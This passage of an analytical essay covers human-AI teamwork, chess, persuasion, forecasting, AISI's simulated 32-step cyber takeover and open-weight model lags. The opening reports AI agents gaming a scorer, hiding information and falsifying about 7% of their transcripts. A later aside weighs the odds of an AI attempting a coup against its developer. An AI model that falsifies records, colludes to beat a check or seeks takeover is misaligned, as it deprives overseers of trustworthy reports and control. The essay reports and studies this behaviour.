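All the agents also came from one developer and were taking the same test, so their behaviour is not evidence that systems from rival companies would cooperate, or that an older model would side with its successor against its users. METR describes an effort to beat a scorer, not a plan to take power from people. A reader's comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong also quotes a case in which an agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

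The damage to the records matters more for augmentation, because a supervisor would normally read an agent's transcripts to find out what it had done. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read these transcripts, and they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

It is still unclear why the agents behaved this way. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the explanation might be simple, since an AI system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever is judging it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough answer would require independent researchers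 to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data.

The investigators had to rely on AI as well. Three of them worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They couldn't read everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

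## What experiments show when people and AI work together

A person working with an AI system can match the system's performance by accepting its answers. Experiments test whether people do this and whether they add anything of their own. The result can depend on whether researchers compare the pair with the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of the two does better alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people picked out fake hotel reviews and classified photographs of birds. An AI system suggested an answer each time, and 73% of its answers were right on each task.

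| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

AI suggestions raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by 14 percentage points, but people would have been even more accurate if they had followed every suggestion. At identifying birds in images, people working with AI were more accurate than either people or AI alone.

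Comparing a person and an AI working together with the person alone is useful to an employer who has to keep a person in the job anyway. It can't show whether the AI has an advantage over people who work with it, because it leaves out what the AI could do alone. METR's trials with software developers, for example, compared developers who had AI with developers who didn't. Comparing the pair with the AI alone does answer the question. Comparing the pair with the better of the two also shows whether combining them helped. When the AI is better than the person, the last two comparisons give the same result.

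### From freestyle to correspondence chess

In freestyle chess, which Garry Kasparov proposed, players may use any help they like, including chess programs. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament in 2005 with three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they defeated teams of strong grandmasters, although neither was rated above 1700, the level of a club player. Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, did not reach the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that its 16- and 32-processor versions both went out in the main tournament, and that the larger one had some human help.

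The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each player then explored different lines, and they compared evaluations from two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged, and they could sometimes see further ahead than the engine had calculated.

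They had also prepared well. Before the decisive game against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, Stephen had played hundreds of games in the opening to test ideas, and he had found a strong pawn move in a recent correspondence game. Opening books rated the position as safe for Black because White usually retreated a bishop instead of playing that move.

Their opponents could use engines too, so the victory mainly shows that skill in using a machine can matter more than skill at chess. Hydra's failure is better evidence that engines alone were still weaker than humans working with engines, but it comes from a single tournament.

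Two years later, engines playing alone had nearly caught up with people using engines. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the 112 participants in the sixth tournament let their engines play automatically. An engine running alone on 32 processors won the main event, and five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines without human partners. ZackS, the name under which the 2005 winners had played, came 54th. People still won the final, in which the 32-processor engine came sixth. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the winners were Vasik Rajlich, the programmer behind the engine Rybka, and his wife Iweta, a chess master.

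*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a later analysis, found that freestyle teams and computers alone performed about equally well. It compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with a similar number by computers alone, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams held 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the engine's top move, but slightly fewer than half of the top places when ranked by the average size of their mistakes.

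Correspondence chess gives people more time to contribute. Players have days for each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world championship, describes how he used to beat opponents by out-researching them. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling because it led to an ending with White a pawn up. Edwards saw that Black could block that ending and draw, so he moved a rook instead and won a different ending.

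Edwards says neural-network engines changed this within about two years. When he checked his old games with them, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He won his world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He thought people's main remaining hope was to manoeuvre at great length in positions with locked pawns. He tried this in the final, but his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed a draw. He chose another plan, and the game was still drawn, after 119 moves.

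For the next final, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one of the players had died. Ten players shared the title. By August 2026, players in the following final had finished 54% of their games, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, in the next year's report).

All the finalists use strong engines and no engine plays alone, so these draws show only that no finalist's own contribution is enough to win. They don't prove that people have become a handicap. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so an engine playing alone might draw all its games too.

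Gwern Branwen, who had argued with Szabo about specialised machines, expected any useful combination of person and machine to last at most ten years before the person became a liability, according to a comment quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018). A reader objected that chess has limited options and no hidden information, so it is weak evidence about most human work. Gwern replied that, by that reasoning, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have generalised from chess when teams of people and machines were still winning.

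### Experiments with earlier AI systems

Experiments on other tasks address the reader's objection better than more chess would. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images.

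The researchers used Hedges' *g* to combine results from tests with different scoring systems. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 |
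| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as "fake" or "genuine". In creation tasks, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with a lot of routine filling-in, which a machine can do. In most of the decision tasks, the AI made a complete decision and the person then decided the same question again.

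The results depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where the AI was better, the pair scored 0.74 above the person and 0.54 below the AI. Very roughly, people working with AI got a little more than halfway from their own level to the AI's.

Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two working alone sets a demanding standard, because choosing the better one requires knowing in advance which it is. Even so, when the AI was better than the person, the team did substantially worse than the AI alone. Two common remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

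### Generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the most unusual experiments). Most of the research doesn't address this second comparison, since only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI working alone.

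Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. The researchers warn that this is only an association, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take a long time to publish, so few can have used the models of 2026.

Studies of professional work vary more. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, describes three.

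In law, the evaluation company Vals AI compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialised legal products at writing research reports. The lawyers, who could use digital legal search tools, scored 69%. ChatGPT scored 74%, and the specialised products scored between 76% and 78%. So the AI systems beat people who had an older kind of machine, though by only five to nine points. The study did not test lawyers using the AI products, and it left out several of the best-known legal AI products.

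Researchers at New York University and Emory University tested adverts for beauty products. In an online trial, adverts made entirely by AI got 19% more clicks. Adverts that people made and AI then edited did worse than those people made without AI. The researchers did not test having people edit adverts made by AI. People also had an advantage unrelated to the quality of their work, because viewers who learned that AI had made an advert became almost a third less likely to buy the product.

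In a study of medical diagnosis, the order in which ChatGPT and a doctor worked seems to have mattered. When ChatGPT gave a diagnosis first and a doctor gave a second opinion, the pair did better than either alone. When the doctor went first, the pair did worse than ChatGPT alone. Kahn gives no scores, so it is unclear how large these differences were. But the study is a counterexample to the idea that a human partner can only make a capable model's results worse.

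### Work that takes days

Most of these tasks are short, and people still do a good deal on longer ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months, and that would take a person four to eight hours, involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI concludes that agents still require significant human steering, but its figure does not show how many of the interventions were necessary. A researcher might have intervened because a task was failing, or only because they had changed their mind about what they wanted. The agents completed a large minority of these tasks without intervention, and their success rate generally rose between January and July. An AI system judged which tasks succeeded, and researchers chose which ones to delegate.

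OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days' worth of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation, but high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when agents have to make those judgements themselves. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model usually receives. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing time to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers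 then graded the agent's papers on the conference's six-point scale.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. Yet the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1.

Both agents began with ideas much like those of the original authors but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both also had AI systems review their drafts. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the most serious ones among many minor complaints. Although the agents needed to start again, they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Both finished with more than half of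 their model credit unspent.

A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results. The study covers only two papers, and the graders, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew that AI had written the submissions. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had already argued publicly that people would stay in charge of AI. The team released its reviews and many of its records so others could check the work. Stronger models have appeared since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

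Kirgis and colleagues did not test people working with the agents, so they can't say how much a human partner would have improved these papers. But the failures suggest where one could have helped. An experienced researcher might have needed only a few minutes to tell an agent that its dataset was too small to support its conclusion.

### Knowing when the machine is wrong

A person who checks an AI system's answers can improve the results by correcting wrong ones or worsen them by changing right ones. In the bird experiment, the AI was wrong about 27 of every 100 photographs. People working with the AI got 17 more right than it did alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes. On hotel reviews, people changed more right answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

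This may explain why the same person can improve one model's answers and worsen the next model's. Suppose someone checks 1,000 answers, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and makes 5% of the right ones wrong.

| AI's right answers | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Pair's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 180 | 35 | 845 |
| 800 | 120 | 40 | 880 |
| 900 | 60 | 45 | 915 |
| 960 | 24 | 48 | 936 |
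| 980 | 12 | 49 | 943 |

The person's skill is the same in every row, and the pair's results keep improving. But once the AI gets more than about 92% right, it does better alone than with the person. Even someone who corrected every mistake could add only 20 right answers in the last row, compared with 300 in the first.

Real people would adapt to a better model. They might trust it more and change fewer of its answers, and someone who changed none would do exactly as well as the model. But they might also correct a smaller share of its mistakes, because the remaining ones are likely to be harder to spot.

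The human contribution to a fixed task therefore tends to shrink as models improve, and chess is the clearest case. The two meta-analyses can't confirm this as a general trend. Human-AI teams did worse than the better partner alone by an average of 0.23 in the first and 0.35 in the second, but the margins of error overlap and the experiments involved different tasks.

However, when a model becomes reliable at short tasks, people give it longer ones, on which it again makes mistakes they can catch. Chris Kercher, a lawyer at Quinn Emanuel, told Kahn that junior lawyers there used to spend days researching and drafting memos. Now AI writes the drafts, and the junior lawyers check and edit them. He thinks senior lawyers often gain the most from AI because they can quickly tell whether an argument is sound and whether it might persuade a particular judge. Junior lawyers could later lack this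 skill if they no longer get the practice that taught it to senior lawyers.

Vaccaro and colleagues similarly changed how they worked for their 2026 analysis, using AI agents to search for studies, screen 15,495 records and extract the results. The three researchers set the rules in advance and checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They acknowledge that these checks were small and that the agents may have missed studies or misread them.

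In experiments that compare an AI system working alone with people who have AI, the people usually have the same system. In the predecessor argument, they have an older one, so they face a harder test. On a task where people add nothing, they trail by the full difference between the two systems if they let the older one work by itself, and by more if they interfere.

People may stay ahead, even with older machines, on tasks where they still add good judgement. The original researchers behind the two NeurIPS papers did better than agents running a recent model, whatever tools the researchers had used. A direct test would give people last year's model and let this year's model work alone. Naroditsky's match against Stockfish was such a test, and he lost heavily, but people already had little left to add in chess.

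## How much a capability gap is worth

When Stockfish 5 beat Naroditsky and Rybka, its rating was 240 points higher than Rybka's. Chess players can turn a lead like that into a forecast. In the Elo rating system, a player who leads by *D* points should score, on average,

*E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))*

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A 240-point lead gives 0.80, or 3.2 points from four games. Stockfish scored 3.5, roughly what one would expect if Naroditsky had added nothing to Rybka.

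Now suppose a developer releases a new AI system every year, and each one is 100 points stronger than the last at some contest.

| Opponent of the newest system | Lead | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's system | 100 | 64% |
| Two years old | 200 | 76% |
| Three years old | 300 | 85% |
| Four years old | 400 | 91% |
| Five years old | 500 | 95% |

Every 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so 500 points multiply them by almost 18. A system can therefore have a small lead over the previous generation and still dominate an older one. If systems gain 100 points a year, people who upgrade every year face a new system that scores 64% against their own, while people who stopped upgrading five years ago face one that scores 95%.

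The value of a 64% chance of winning each game depends on how many games are played. Leaving draws aside, the weaker side wins a single game 36% of the time, but in a match of 100 games, the stronger side has a better than 99% chance of winning more games than it loses. Competition between firms for thousands of customers resembles the long match. A coup is closer to a single game, and an AI system that expected its developer to shut it down after a failed attempt would take a large risk at those odds.

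Competition between people and AI differs from chess in several ways, which don't all favour the same side. Unlike chess players, who start with equal pieces, people start with nearly all the world's money, armies and legal authority. They can also change the rules or refuse to play. But a fast AI system with many copies wouldn't have to take turns, and could make thousands of moves before anyone replied. Chess players also begin each game with a full set of pieces, but a company that loses a market or a country that loses territory starts the next contest weaker, so a 64% advantage could grow from one round to the next.

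### Room for improvement

A better system can pull ahead only if the task leaves room to do better. Grace calls this *headroom*, the distance between the best performance people now reach and the best possible. She guesses that the fields that matter have a lot of it, but considers the question open.

Some tasks clearly leave little room for AI to outperform people. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. If today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be, as Grace suggests, even a perfect designer could improve them by only about 5%. Some very difficult tasks may also leave little room. Grace doubts that AI can predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

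Grace expects more headroom in tasks where thinking time is the bottleneck and doing the work twice as fast is twice as good, and in tasks that people do by clumsy methods. For example, people can hold only a few digits in their heads, so one might have predicted before calculators existed that machines would far outdo them at arithmetic. Grace suspects that her own thinking about macroeconomics is similarly clumsy, because it uses intuitions she developed for water.

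Competition is harder to classify. A lawyer only needs to be better than the opposing lawyer, so further improvement keeps helping. But if both sides improve equally, neither gains. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with the same outcomes as before. Until both sides had AI, though, a defendant whose lawyer had none would still lose badly.

Competitors can also run out of headroom, which may be one reason why the finalists in correspondence chess now draw almost every game.

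### Strategy in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman argue that headroom shrinks as decisions reach further into the future. They compare this to weather forecasting. Over days or weeks, forecasts that need enormous amounts of computing beat simple rules by a wide margin. Further out, their errors grow until they do no better than a simple baseline, such as the seasonal average.

Extra skill brings little advantage in a chaotic system because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Someone who measures today's weather ten times as accurately can then forecast less than seven days further ahead, because the errors need only 3.3 doublings to return to their original size. Each further tenfold improvement in accuracy adds the same number of days.

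Barak and Edelman expect companies and countries to behave similarly, because their future depends on many people who are hard to predict. They therefore think an all-AI firm would gain little from its AI chief executive. As evidence about people, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, collected by Dal Bó and colleagues. The average score is about 5 and the standard deviation about 2.

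| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
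| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The leaders, whose decisions have the longest horizons, score slightly lower than the professionals and mostly earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. They add that companies, which pay chief executives so much, could presumably hire cleverer ones if that helped.

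But doctors don't come from the top 0.1% either, so by the same test, processing information would not be the key to medicine, which Barak and Edelman list as a field that demands more of it. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, and those who run the largest companies score almost as high as lawyers. This would make sense if ability were worth more when more depends on the decision, though cleverer people might also just be better at getting promoted. The table shows who gets each job, which depends partly on how people are selected, and universities select doctors by exam while voters select mayors without one.

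The larger problem is that all these averages lie within 0.8 standard deviations of one another, so they provide little evidence about a system that might be much further from all of them. Such a system might also work a thousand times faster than a person or copy itself, and the army's tests didn't measure the effect of either ability.

Unpredictability may not protect people as much as Barak and Edelman suggest. It makes elaborate ten-year plans useless for everyone, but whoever notices a change first and adapts has an advantage. An AI system that could predict the next year no better than a human chief executive might still win by revising its plans every hour.

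### A prediction about the limits of skill

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor turned a similar view into a testable prediction. They argued that in many fields, including forecasting and persuasion, people are already near the limit of possible performance, and most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because the events themselves are partly random.

Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted at length in the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Their comparison was with trained people, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". A reply called *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions as already falsified or soon to be.

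### Persuasion

AI has since beaten some very good human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paired online participants with a person or an AI system that tried to change their minds about a British policy in a text conversation. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The table gives the average shift compared with a non-political chat.

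| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Across the experiments on laypeople and debaters, no individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI average.

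None of the human persuaders had AI help during the conversations. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send text written by AI. Forty-three of the debaters had help beforehand from a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards but showed no statistically significant gain in persuasiveness.

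The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and reply length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

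This matters for the predecessor argument because older models also write long replies quickly. A canvasser who pasted in answers from last year's model might get most of the same benefit, as long as they didn't check each one. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this. They showed that AI has a large lead over people who have to write for themselves, but how far it leads persuaders with this kind of help is still unknown.

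Their experiments on attitudes also don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, since changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's own interest. In another experiment, which comes closer, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. The result may not carry over to a sacrifice people would regret, since many are glad to give a few pence to a good cause. It is stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction, because if the canvassers had been near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI could not have outperformed them by so much.

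The AI's lead over humans was also much smaller months later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, about ten months after most of the conversations on policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. A persuader with such a lead could still decide a vote held the next day, but would have to keep talking to people to hold their support for years.

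### Forecasting

In forecasting, people compete with more help, since they already use AI for research. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants in this online tournament estimate the chances of events over about four months. The questions included whether any EU country would restrict data centres and how much oil would cost. Many of the people the winner beat probably had AI help.

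The win surprised other forecasters. Users of Metaculus, the site that runs the cup, had put the chance of an AI victory that summer at 15%. But luck plays a large part in a tournament of about fifty questions, and the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world.

Teams of professionals provide a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. Metaculus later scored the combined forecasts of ten of these professionals against those of a team of leading bots on 99 questions from the first months of 2026. The professionals won by 1.25 points, well within the margin of error, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

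These professionals may have had AI help as well. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, reports that top human forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. So their near-tie with the bots doesn't prove that people could do as well without AI.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI had reached parity with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its benchmark ForecastBench. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where the price of a bet reflects how likely bettors think an event is. ForecastBench gives forecasters that price. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that no forecaster had beaten the market price. A forecaster can therefore do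 well on these questions by staying close to that price, so parity on them is weak evidence of equal skill.

The forecasting prediction has held so far, because AI has matched people at forecasting but not meaningfully outperformed them. Alexander considers forecasting a good test of whether there is something special about the human level. If AI stops improving once it reaches that level, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. If it keeps improving at the recent rate, it should be well beyond the best human forecasters within a year or so.

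Strategy also needs conditional forecasts, which these tournaments mostly leave out. For example, a government choosing between two policies wants to know what would happen under each. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these forecasts. That supports Barak and Edelman's doubts about AI strategists for now, though the same experts expect AI to improve gradually.

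A lead in forecasting can be worth a great deal for a short time. One developer's AI turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, a return of more than fifty thousandfold. Alexander asked him whether he could repeat that return, which would have made him richer than almost anyone alive. He said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

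### A 32-step attack

On some tasks, almost succeeding is worth little. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over fully. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Anthropic's next model, Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts.

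The newer model completed about 40% more steps than the older one and took over three in ten networks, while the older model took over none. When an attack requires a chain of steps, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. An attacker that has the same chance of success at every step, and only one try at each, needs a success rate of 96.3% per step to finish 30% of the time and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time.

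AISI later tested a newer *checkpoint*, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint achieved a complete takeover in six of ten attempts, twice the earlier checkpoint's rate, without a new generation of model. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

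An attacker with an older model might make up some of the difference by spending more on computing, but if both sides spent more, the gap could widen. AISI found that models generally got further when it let them process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and that recent models gained the most from the extra computing.

AISI's simulation, however, had no active defenders or defensive software, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The attacker also started with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

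The results therefore show how much better one attacker is than another when nobody resists, but not how either would do against defenders who also use AI. Those defenders could find and repair the same weaknesses first, although access controls on the most cyber-capable models may leave some of them with older ones. Defenders may also benefit from the number of steps in an attack. Stopping half of all attempts at a single step that the attacker can neither repeat nor avoid would roughly halve the rate of complete takeovers, even if the defenders were weak everywhere else. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to its simulations, which would begin to measure how much active defense helps.

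## How long a lead lasts and who holds the previous generation

Defenders need access to last year's AI to use it against this year's. Their access depends on how quickly other developers match the leader and whether those developers' models reach the people who need them. The *lag* is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Nobody can observe it in advance, so researchers estimate it from how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level.

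### Seven weeks at the top

Leads among frontier developers are short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest score for 352 days. Seventeen more models led between February 2024 and June 2026, but their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

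These figures are for individual models, and a company's lead can last longer. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has "changed hands 17 times", but some of those changes were between OpenAI models. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until o1 overtook it and led for another 98. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months, which Epoch AI counts as two shorter leads.

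Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even if the rise is within the margin of error. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 points to 161.00. A bank that can buy from all of these companies never has to be far behind the best model on sale.

### The lag of open-weight models

Some organisations can't rely on a closed model. A hospital may be unwilling to send patient records to an AI company, and a foreign government may fear losing access. The lead that matters to these users is the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one.

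In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI that open-weight models had been four months behind the leading model on average since the start of the year, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Benchmark results vary by chance, so they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the recalculations.

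The test is lenient, because a model can pass it even if it is probably worse. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. They also warn that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The lag also varies by task. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

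In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open-weight models lag in cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks that each required a particular skill, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI had previously found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

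AISI treats the result from the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that open-weight models may not repeat the jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later test with its American counterpart gives this warning some support. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 at attacking flaws in the Chrome browser but much worse than the leading American models.

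The AI researcher Raschka (2026) gives the newest figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a different index. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
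| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so its users were 93 days behind. Anyone restricted to American open-weight models had to use Ergo, which was 177 days behind.

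A model's lag in days doesn't show how useful it is. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, although it caused a sensation in January 2025. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, people with open-weight models gained more between 2025 and 2026 than the change in the lag suggests, because the models became good enough for such work.

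The lag could grow again. Many leading open-weight models come from China, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could reach nine months. The United States has tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other Asian countries. American developers have also made it harder to use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

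### Models that outsiders can't use

All these measurements leave out models that a developer uses but hasn't released. Epoch AI notes that closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and Raschka adds that they may have reached a given score earlier with a private model.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The lag measured from release is four months, but the developer had the capability for seven months before anyone could download an equivalent model. Followers also can't copy the outputs of an unreleased model, so keeping it private can slow them down, much as hoarding ideas does in Kokotajlo's account.

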